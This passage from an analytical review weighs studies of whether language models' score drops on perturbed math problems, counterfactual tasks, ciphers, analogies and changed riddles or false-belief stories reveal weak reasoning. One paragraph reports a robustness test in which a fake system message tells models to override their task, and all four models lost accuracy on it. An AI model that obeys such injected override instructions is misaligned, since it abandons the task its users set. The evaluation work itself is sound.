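The re-evaluation by Długosz and colleagues did not cover the version of the test on which scores fell by far the most. In this version, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the kiwi problem, Oliver picks twice as many kiwis on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is still 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both calculated 88 kiwis for Sunday, but then subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

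Every model tested lost accuracy, from 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview to 65.7 for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. GPT-4o lost 32, though new names and numbers had barely affected it. Phi-3-medium improved only from 29.4% to 30.2% when shown eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause, even though these should have made the right steps obvious. The much weaker Gemma 2B rose from 4.7% to 48.3% with the same examples, but it may just have copied their steps, which in this case gives the right answer.

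Luck and larger numbers can't explain drops this large. Mirzadeh and colleagues think models turn statements into operations without understanding them. But a model might also be treating the clause as a hint that the small kiwis don't count, since school problems rarely mention a number for no reason.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this second explanation. Apple never released its clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. With all the new clauses included, scores dropped about as much as they had originally. GPT-5.5 then selected the 117 clauses it judged truly irrelevant. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For example, GPT-5.5 kept a clause saying that Luis took three unpaid days off in February, in a question about a later month. It excluded a clause saying that officials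 reviewed three of Qasim's baskets and counted them as two-pointers, because that could change the score.

Removing clauses like the one about Qasim is clearly right, but the filter also removed "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which most people would ignore when working out what something costs now. If language models in general tend to treat irrelevant numbers as relevant, a model that sorts the clauses will remove exactly the ones that other models get wrong. The drop also vanished when a different model did the sorting and kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but that model could have the same tendency. So strong models can ignore a clause that is plainly irrelevant, and ambiguity probably caused some of the original failures. Ambiguity is a less plausible explanation for the answer of 185 kiwis, but that answer alone doesn't show whether the model misread "smaller"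 or assumed that every number must count.

### Do stronger models still drop?

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) returned to the 100 original problems in August 2026 and altered them in seven ways, each at several levels of severity. The table gives the percentage of right answers for six of the seven ways, with heavier changes to the text weighted more.

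| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typos and noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| New format | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Padding on the same topic | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

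Edits that don't alter the underlying problem barely affect the scores of the two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding irrelevant sentences lowers GPT-4o-mini's score by more than 20 points. An automatic check had confirmed that these sentences were irrelevant, so ambiguity can't fully explain the drop in weaker models' scores.

All four models do worse when someone adds a conflicting instruction, such as a fake system message that tells them to override the task. This mostly tests whom a model obeys. In the seventh group, Golsefid made the problems unanswerable. When the premise was impossible, the three company-hosted models objected only 7 or 8% of the time and otherwise tended to calculate a number. This resembles the case of the plan to carry water in a slotted spoon, and here too the set-up makes failure more likely, because the prompt told every model to return a final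 number.

School arithmetic may be too easy to reveal much about strong models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered six multiple-choice tests on subjects including science and logic, and looked for the change in each group that lowered scores most. The worst change to individual words, such as typos or missing small words, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points. A typical change lowers scores less, because these figures describe the worst case in each group. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its loss on three kinds of word-level change only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

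The researchers checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. This means that the right answer stayed the same, but it doesn't mean that the questions stayed equally hard, because people also find a text full of typos harder to read. Paraphrase is a fairer test of understanding, and there Claude Opus 4.5 hardly moves. (GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, though, and may have made some questions clearer.)

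An average can also hide questions that go from right to wrong while others go the opposite way. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in a model's results into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

$Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question, and $P$ is the version of the question. The first term is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large when the model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. If a model gets all four versions of one question right and two of the four versions of another, the total variance is 0.1875, and two thirds of that (0.125) comes from the wording. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and over a quarter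 for the commercial ones.

This is a reason not to trust small differences between models, and a single change reordered the six open models in 63% of cases. But the share isn't a failure rate, because a model that is right 99% of the time and fails only on an occasional odd version would have a share close to 100%. The researchers also ran each version only once, so any randomness in a model's answers counts as sensitivity to wording.

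### When new inputs expose a near-perfect score

The largest recent drop in a strong model's score comes from programming. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict what short Python functions return. For example, a function that adds the letter "a" to the end of its input returns "x9ja" when given "x9j". The functions come from CRUXEval, a public test set that supplies one input for each function. The researchers generated ten new inputs for each of 684 functions. In a separate experiment, they rewrote the code without changing what it does, or gave its variables unrelated names.

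Both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.1% on the original inputs. GPT-5.2 scored 79.6% on the new inputs and about 76% on the rewritten or renamed code, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% and at least 95.8%. The new inputs can't have been much harder, since Gemini did just as well on them, and GPT-5.2's 20-point drop over 684 functions is too large to be luck.

The score on the original inputs also depended on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers reworded them to ask for attention to data types and possible errors, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones. The gap disappeared because the score on the original inputs fell. One explanation is contamination. The model may have recalled published answers when both the instructions and the input were familiar, and had to work the answer out when either changed. Spiess and colleagues don't establish this.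 The new instructions sometimes made the model predict errors that don't occur, in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, and they leave the rest of the fall unexplained. They also ran the company models on default settings, which may allow some models more reasoning than others. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Nano beat GPT-5.2 on every altered version.

GPT-5.2 got every input right for only 56% of the functions, which the researchers treat as a sign of weak understanding. But if it had an independent 80% chance of getting each input right, it would get all ten right for only about one function in ten. Its successes cluster by function, and for more than half of the functions it has some method that worked on every input they tried, which is close to understanding in the working sense, at least for those functions.

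### What a drop supports

Gemma 2 9B's score falls from 87% to 79% on the altered school problems, so at least eight of every 87 right answers depended on something that the variants lack. That is a good reason to stop quoting the 87%, but the model still solved 79% of problems it had very probably never seen in that form, and anyone who thinks it can't reason at all has to explain those answers. A fall as large as Phi-3-mini's 65.7 points is far more damaging to the claim that a model can reason, because it leaves so few right answers to explain, provided that the clauses added to the problems really were irrelevant.

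The score after the change is therefore usually better evidence than the size of the drop. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost only 0.3 points on the new program inputs, but its score before the change was just 12.5%.

To test whether altering a problem changed its difficulty, researchers can give both versions to people whose understanding nobody doubts. McCoy and colleagues gave HANS to people, whose scores ruled out the explanation that the items were simply too hard. Kutakh suggests the same check for the school problems on which every method fails. The check would be even more useful for problems with irrelevant clauses. If people also subtract the small kiwis, a model's answer of 185 is poor evidence that it understands less than they do.

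## What does it show when a model fails under altered rules?

A counterfactual task changes one of a problem's rules, rather than only its names, numbers or wording. It keeps the procedure for reaching the answer but replaces a convention that people normally take for granted, such as counting in tens. A solver that understands the procedure should be able to follow it under the new convention, while one that has only learned the usual answers should make mistakes.

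### Adding in base 9

To add 27 and 62 in base 10, one adds the right-hand digits (7 + 2 = 9), then the left-hand digits (2 + 6 = 8), and gets 89. The procedure in base 9 is the same, except that one carries at nine instead of ten, because the digits run only from 0 to 8 and the left-hand digit counts nines. Seven and two make nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1 again, which gives 100. One can check this by converting to base 10, where the two numbers are 25 and 56 and their sum is 81, which is nine nines, or 100 in base 9.

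Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, designed 11 tasks like this one. (They are not the team that wrote about the slotted spoon.) They describe a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the problem and $w$ is the set of conventions in force, so that

$$f_{\text{base 10}}(27, 62) = 89, \qquad f_{\text{base 9}}(27, 62) = 100.$$

An ordinary test varies $x$ and leaves $w$ alone. These tests vary $w$.

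A model might fail just because it hasn't understood the new convention. Wu and colleagues therefore added easier questions about the convention alone. For base 9, they asked which number comes next (after 18, for example, comes 20). The table shows results in per cent on six of the tasks for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Check on the new rule | Usual rule | Altered rule |
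|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 90.0 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Predicting what a program returns | Lists numbered from 1, not 0 | 90.9 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Judging what follows from premises | Premises contradict common sense | 97.4 | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| Placing objects on a map | North and south swapped | 100.0 | 98.0 | 71.0 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 100.0 | 87.8 | 53.6 |
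| Completing a set in a card game | One matching rule altered | 96.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4 mostly passed the checks, so misreading the instructions can't explain drops this large. The three weaker models passed the base-9 check only 48% to 77% of the time, so their scores of under 10% on the sums are harder to interpret.

Wu and colleagues concede that there may be no objective way to tell whether the altered tasks were harder. Sums in base 9, for instance, have slightly more digits on average. But GPT-4 scored 74% in base 16, which needs six extra digit symbols but which programmers use often. It scored 60.2% in base 8, also common in computing, and 56.5% in base 11. How common a base is seems to matter more than how awkward it is, as one would expect if GPT-4 relied partly on remembered sums.

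Another of their arguments for memorisation is weaker. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's score fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 but from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They suggest that memorised sums would hold up better as the numbers get longer. But a solver that makes mistakes in a fixed share of columns would also lose more in base 9, because it makes mistakes more often there. Doubling the number of columns would square its chance of making no mistakes, and 38.6% squared is 14.9%, close to the 14.6% GPT-4 scored.

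The same experiments provide the strongest evidence that GPT-4 could do better than its score of 38.6%. Given 16 worked examples in the prompt, it got 88.4% of the base-9 sums right. There are more than 5,000 possible sums of two two-digit numbers in base 9, so it can't have copied the answers from the examples. Wu and colleagues rightly stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off, but someone who knew only the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

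*Reasoning or Reciting?* also qualifies its main conclusion. GPT-4 and the other models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, which the paper takes as a sign that some skill carries over, and it says that reasoning and reciting can coexist "in a continuum". That interpretation fits the addition results better than the chess results. Half of the 400 chess openings were legal, so GPT-4's accuracy of 53.6% is about what guessing would give, and there is no sign that its skill at the usual game carried over to the altered one.

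Testing a model on only one altered rule can also mislead. Google's PaLM 2 placed objects correctly 84% of the time on a normal map, 91% on a map turned upside down, and 38% on a map turned by 90 degrees. GPT-4 scored 9% on the upside-down map, so if that had been the only altered map tested, PaLM 2 would have looked like the model that understood directions.

The experiments included no people, so they leave out the comparison that matters most. Wu and colleagues expect that people might do worse under unfamiliar rules when short of time, but could adapt with enough time. This guess is plausible for base 9, which children can learn.

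### Common tasks and common answers

If the frequency of a base matters, frequency should also matter in tasks that have no "usual" version. McCoy, who had earlier led the work on HANS, tested this with ciphers. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so with a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". There are 25 possible shifts, and three are much more common online than the rest. People use 13 to hide spoilers on forums, and tutorials explain the cipher with 1 or 3, the shift Julius Caesar used.

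In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences written in a shift cipher, and gave it the shift and an example. It decoded 82% of them with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2.

This is better evidence than most altered-rule results because other explanations are hard to find. A shift of 2 requires no more counting than a shift of 3, and a lack of room to write out steps would affect both equally. McCoy and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that it receives as single tokens, and it got 99.9% right, so the problem wasn't that it didn't know which letters the words contained, as it may be with "strawberry". A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would almost certainly manage 2, if only by shifting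 by 1 twice. When answering directly, GPT-4 evidently wasn't using a general method of shifting letters.

Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76% accuracy, and from the second letters with 3%. It sorted words in alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and in reverse alphabetical order with 32%. Reversing an order does not seem to be harder in itself, since GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending (82%) and descending order (80%). In a large sample of web text, "alphabetical order" is about 150 times as frequent as its reverse, while the two orders for numbers are about equally common.

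Accuracy also depended on the answer. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of jumbled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Its mistakes were often fluent. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' theorem:

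$$P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{sentence}) \, P(\text{sentence})$$

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every sentence but the correct one, so it doesn't matter how common each sentence is. A model that decodes the cipher imperfectly gives several sentences some chance. If the code fits the right sentence ten times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 50 times as common, the model will favour the wrong one by five to one.

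McCoy and colleagues say only that the rare tasks are harder for models, not that models can't do them. They used simple prompts for that reason, since a claim that a model can't do a task would have to hold for every way of asking. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy later studied shift ciphers with models that wrote out their steps, and found signs of real reasoning alongside the effects of memory and probability.

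Training for reasoning removed most of the difference between common and rare tasks. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones. Its scores on the other pairs of common and rare tasks were also close. The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all start with "i". o1 also wrote far more hidden reasoning for the rare acronyms and ciphers than for the common ones. This is weak evidence against understanding, since a person would also take longer over an unfamiliar version of a task they fully understood.

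o1's accuracy on shift ciphers still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. A person decoding by hand may also guess the end of a word from its first letters and make mistakes when the text is nonsense, but nobody tested people on these items.

### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

If "abcd" changes to "abce", what should "ijkl" change to? Most people answer "ijkm", because the last letter moved one place along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string problems like this as a small, clean setting for studying analogy. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave many of them to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that it had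 an emergent ability to reason by analogy. The scores supported the claim that GPT-3 could solve these problems, but didn't show whether it could do so without the familiar alphabet.

Damian Hodel and Jevin West reported in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 did worse on analogies when they gave it a made-up alphabet that starts x, y, l, k, w. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported a similar result in February 2024. That November, they reported a fuller study in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, testing three GPT models and more than 250 people. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols.

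On the simplest problems, people got 75% right across all alphabets and did about equally well with each, while GPT-4 got 45% right. The accuracy of all three models fell when the alphabet changed, and fell most with symbols. The gap between people and GPT-4 was smaller on harder problems, where the second string also differed in some other way, such as being longer or in reverse order. On those, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 averaged 27%.

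These results showed that the altered version was no harder for people, which Wu and colleagues could only assume. They also made it hard to argue that GPT-3's original scores reflected a general skill it could apply to any ordered list. It was less clear whether the models lacked the ability to reason by analogy.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (April 2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to the first two challenges. They argued that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count to find each letter's position, and language models count badly, so a failure might come from counting rather than analogy. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. It typically wrote code to look up the letters' positions, then worked out the rule itself. In one problem, the last letter of a string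 moved from position 15 to position 17, and GPT-4 concluded that it should move the last letter of the next string two places along.

GPT-4 with code did about as well as people, and much better than GPT-4 without code. It solved 40 of 60 problems in which letters moved by one place and 30 of 60 in which they moved by two. It failed all 20 problems that involved repairing a broken sequence, but in 16 of them it followed another rule that also fitted the example. Performance was nearly the same on a second scrambled alphabet, which GPT-4 can't have seen in training because the researchers had just made it up.

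The retest changed two things at once. GPT-4 without code had to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length and usually did. The improvement might therefore come from having room to reason rather than from help with counting. Either way, GPT-4 could find the rule in an alphabet it had never seen, so the earlier failures don't show that it lacked this ability.

Without being told to, GPT-4 used code to turn the scrambled alphabet back into ordinary numbers. One could object that this removed the change that made the task a test, because GPT-4 never had to reason in the new alphabet. But a person who adds in base 9 by converting to base 10 and back understands base 9 well enough to add in it, and it seems fair to say the same of GPT-4 and the new alphabet.

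The counting explanation has another weakness. Lewis and Mitchell asked their models which letter comes directly after or before a given one in the scrambled alphabet, and the models usually answered correctly. That seems to be all the counting needed for problems in which a letter moves by one place. Millière and Rathkopf defend Webb and colleagues by pointing out that people, like models, must keep track of how many places to move, but can look back at the alphabet on the screen as they do so. Keeping track may therefore be harder for a model than for a person. This would explain the difference in their performance, but it doesn't show that counting caused it.

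Lewis and Mitchell's November study also contains a result that counting can't easily explain. Webb and colleagues' original experiments had included grids of digits with the bottom-right entry missing, such as one with the rows 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 blank. GPT-4 scored 81% on these, and people scored 72%. When Lewis and Mitchell put the blank somewhere else in the grid, people scored 77% and GPT-4 fell to 48%. In a simple example, GPT-4 had named the position of the blank correctly all nine times, so it probably understood what was missing. Replacing the digits with symbols made no difference to how well people or GPT-4 did.

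This is the critics' strongest evidence, because seeing that a row repeats takes no counting wherever the blank is. But here too the prompt asked for only the answer, as briefly as possible, and Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work. They showed that GPT-4's direct answers depended on where the blank was, but whether it could have solved the moved version with room to reason remains untested.

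### Do reasoning models follow new rules?

Models trained with reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct final answers, can still do much worse when a problem's rules are changed, although this training might be expected to make their reasoning more flexible. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on mathematics. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite problems so that each stated a false rule, for example that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. The larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. The smaller model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

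Chen and colleagues call this "definitive evidence" that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. That claim is too strong, because both models still applied the new rule correctly in more than a third of the problems. The study also includes no scores on the rewritten problems from before this training, so we can't tell whether the training made the models more rigid, less rigid or neither.

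Some of the problems are questionable too. One defines the number of divisors by a formula that gives 5 for 12. But 12 has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12), and the model answered 6. It may have failed to follow the rule, or it may have known what a divisor is. Base 9 doesn't raise this difficulty, because "100" is a true answer when read in base 9, but 12 has six divisors in any notation. Another problem defines speed as time divided by distance, and its answer key gives 1/60 "km/h", although the new definition yields hours per kilometre. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, so most are probably sounder than these. Even so, a model that sticks to the familiar rule in such cases may be treating the new one as a mistake.

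Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that tasks like base-9 addition aren't strictly counterfactual, because the solver gets all the information and only has to work through a new problem. Counterfactual reasoning in the strict sense requires inferring something hidden from what actually happened, then working out what would have happened otherwise. One of their programs uses a hidden number $r$. It returns $r - x$ if the input $x$ is 15 or less. For a larger $x$, it returns $x + r$ if $r$ is below 5 and $x \times r$ otherwise. Suppose the program received 10 and returned −6. Then $r$ must be 4, and an input of 20 would have returned 24.

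OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 lost 25% to 40% in accuracy on such questions compared with versions that revealed the hidden number. Inferring the hidden number makes the question harder, so the drop isn't brittleness, and it is little evidence of whether the models can follow an altered rule. It does show that success on altered rules wouldn't settle whether a model can reason about what might have been.

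The same study reports more favourable results for reinforcement learning than Chen and colleagues do. Small Qwen models trained this way on programs with simple "if" conditions became 1.5 to 2 times as accurate on other kinds of program, and also improved on word problems. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions improved on the kind of program they had practised but got worse on the others. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar contrast for stories about what characters think and want. When the researchers changed one detail so that the right answer flipped, for example from "like" to "dislike", models trained by imitation lost 17 points in one comparison and 14 in another, while models trained by reinforcement learning lost 8 and 5. Most of the errors that the reinforcement-trained models still made came from edits that had left the right answer unclear.

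That study changes the story rather than a rule, but both studies suggest that how far a skill carries over depends a good deal on how the model acquired it. Similarly, BERT's failures on HANS were due in large part to training data with few examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

For the strongest recent models, the evidence is indirect. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six of them on open-ended what-if questions in August 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect, especially outside science and technology. Answering these questions requires tracing long chains of real-world consequences, so a poor answer may reflect gaps in knowledge as much as trouble with the premise. None of these studies tests models of that generation on base-9 sums or scrambled alphabets. GPT-4's 38.6% in base 9 is probably a poor guide to how the newer models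 would score, since o1 had already scored 99.9% on the second-letter acronyms that GPT-4 almost always got wrong.

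## What does it show when a model gives the familiar answer to a changed puzzle?

In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident. At the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The surgeon is his mother, which many people miss because they picture a man. In July 2025 the New York hospital group Mount Sinai announced a study in which researchers changed the riddle to say outright that the surgeon was the boy's father. Some commercial language models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

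Soffer, Sorin and colleagues had raised a similar concern about OpenAI's o1 in *ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics* (2024). They also rewrote a standard medical ethics case in which religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. In the new version the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

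The altered riddle contains its own answer, so a model's failure on it can't be excused by saying the change made the task harder. That excuse is arguably available for errors in base 9 addition, which may be harder than addition in base 10.

### How a familiar answer can win

A model probably sees the original riddle many times in pretraining, nearly always with the same answer. It may then repeat that answer for the same reason that GPT-4 replaced correct sentences with common ones when it decoded ciphers. The new words make "mother" less likely, but not by enough to make "father" the more likely answer.

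Psychologists call it the "Einstellung effect" when a well-practised method keeps people from seeing a better one. The 2025 article *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* applies the term to models that get medical questions wrong when a case departs from the usual pattern. People make a similar slip when they are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark and answer "two", even though the ark was Noah's.

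If this explanation is right, most of the wrong answers should be answers to the original puzzle. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The leading models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants. Most of their errors were either the stock solution to the original or a needlessly elaborate one. The stock solutions fit the explanation well, but it is less obvious that the elaborate ones do. Fascendini and colleagues found that models did worse on altered versions of the riddles they remembered best, which also supports the explanation.

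A defender could say that a reader may reasonably assume the writer of a garbled riddle misquoted a famous one. But a person who suspected a misquotation would normally mention it instead of calling the boy's father his mother.

The wrong answer is therefore good evidence that the model didn't rely much on working out who the surgeon could be when it answered the original puzzle correctly. It is weaker evidence that the model can't work this out, because the familiar answer may have displaced a correct one that the model could otherwise have reached.

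### Tests of false belief

Much of the argument over changed puzzles has been about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. Psychologists often test it with stories in which a character has a false belief about where an object is. If the belief were true, a child could answer correctly by saying where the object is, without thinking about anyone's mind.

In one such test, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. Someone who keeps track of what John knows will say he will look in the basket. In another, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate.

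In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories like these to GPT-3.5 and measured the probabilities of different continuations. The model gave 99% to "chocolate" as what Sam believes, and 100% to "popcorn" as what she sees when she opens the bag. Kosinski compared its performance to that of nine-year-old children. According to *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, GPT-4 later solved 90% of his tasks, and he suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of better language skills. He also said that either these models have theory of mind, or the tests that psychologists have long used on children don't measure it.

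Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) ran a broader set of tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B all scored almost perfectly on the false-belief tests, as did people. The July 2026 review *Understanding Large Language Models* warns that GPT-4's training data probably included older tests of this kind. But the models did just as well on new stories that Strachan and colleagues wrote with the same logic. Memory of particular stories can't explain the scores on the new ones, although familiarity with the plot still could.

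Another of their tests gave misleading results in both directions. In one story, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible, and the model has to say whether she knew they were new. The right answer is "no" in every story of this type. LLaMA2-70B beat people on this test, but follow-up questions suggested that it may have tended to say that characters didn't know things. GPT-4 scored badly because it kept replying that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time.

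### Ullman's variations

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied to Kosinski by changing the two stories so that the familiar answer became wrong. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave to that answer when he asked what the character believes.

| Story | Change | Probability of the familiar, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
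| Popcorn | Sam can't read | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend has told Sam what is inside, and Sam believes her | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | The containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

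The results were less uniform when Ullman asked about behaviour. For the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36% as the food Sam loves and is delighted to have found. Ullman had at first reported the opposite result, and traced the difference to an extra space in his original prompt. Because an extra space was enough to reverse the answer, it is weak evidence that the model had a settled view of what Sam thinks.

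Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but completely fails at 213 × 261. It would be silly to credit it with more than 99% success at multiplication, because this is the result we would expect if it had memorised the easy answers. He also thinks researchers should start with a strong presumption against theory of mind in machines, since people readily see minds where there are none.

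He is right that one shouldn't average the results. If a model could pass the standard stories by memory, a hundred passes may be less informative than one failure on a new story. But the multiplication example oversimplifies the point. Multiplying three-digit numbers takes more steps than multiplying 5 by 5, so a person who understands multiplication might also fail without paper. The argument is strongest when the new item is no harder than the old ones.

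The eight failures aren't fully independent either. Ullman noticed that GPT-3.5's answer depended strongly on whether the character read the label at the end of the story. Three of his popcorn stories end that way, and all four cat stories keep the remark that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. The failures are good evidence that GPT-3.5 was following a familiar plot, but they don't amount to eight separate demonstrations that it had no grasp of other minds. (Ullman would remain sceptical even of a model that passed every variant, because people also judge minds by the process behind the behaviour.)

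### Did the changes add further steps?

To answer correctly about a transparent bag, a model has to infer that Sam can see through it, looks, and recognises the popcorn. A model might fail at any of these steps and still be able to reason about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by spelling out the steps one at a time. In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, so guessing would be right half the time.

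GPT-4 was right only 20% of the time. Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference, so it probably didn't fail because it misunderstood "transparent". Adding that Anna looks at the container after reading the label raised the score to 40%, and adding that she recognises what is inside raised it to 90%. A control sentence, in which she recognises what the *label* says, raised it to only 27%, so the improvement didn't come just from making the story longer.

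Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 wasn't relying only on surface similarity, because their improved stories were no closer to the standard test than the ones it had failed. That seems right. But the helpful sentence states what Anna knows, so the model didn't have to work this out from what she could see, which is a large part of theory of mind, as Pi and colleagues concede. Their result counts against the claim that GPT-4 had no such ability, but it doesn't show that the model had as much of it as its 90% on the standard stories suggested. The model also had to reply in at most 30 tokens, which left it little room to work through the steps.

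The objection fits some of Ullman's variants better than others. In one, Sam filled the bag herself, so recognizing that she knows what is in it requires no reasoning about glass.

Ullman assumed that his changes wouldn't matter to anyone who has theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues gave such variants to 757 people, who failed half of them. The GPT models did poorly too. The researchers couldn't tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar plot or had overlooked physical facts such as transparency. Either way, people who have theory of mind fail these variants much more often than Ullman supposed, so a model's failure is weaker evidence that it lacks theory of mind.

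### Training on stories about beliefs

The tests themselves can contain shortcuts, and *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* found them in four of eight popular datasets in June 2026. One of the four, Hi-ToM, includes questions such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. A solver can ignore Emma and Jack and name where the beans were when Nathan left, and this rule gives the right answer 95% of the time. Training on data with shortcuts can also lower a model's score on other datasets. After training on another dataset with shortcuts, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 62% to about 95% on that dataset's questions but fell from 44% to about 35% on Hi-ToM.

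The researchers therefore compared imitation with reinforcement learning on datasets in which they had found no shortcuts. The model trained by imitation, or supervised training, learned to give the right answer directly, while the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote out its reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of right answers on two datasets, before and after GPT-5 rewrote a detail to flip the answer.

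| Training | OpenToM, original | OpenToM, rewritten | ToMATO, original | ToMATO, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 46.0 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| Supervised | 83.1 | 66.0 | 87.9 | 73.8 |
| Reinforcement | 89.1 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 85.3 |

A model that always gave the familiar answer would get the original right and the rewritten version wrong. If $a$ is accuracy on the originals and $b$ is accuracy on the rewritten stories, the share of correctly answered originals whose rewritten versions the model also gets right is at least

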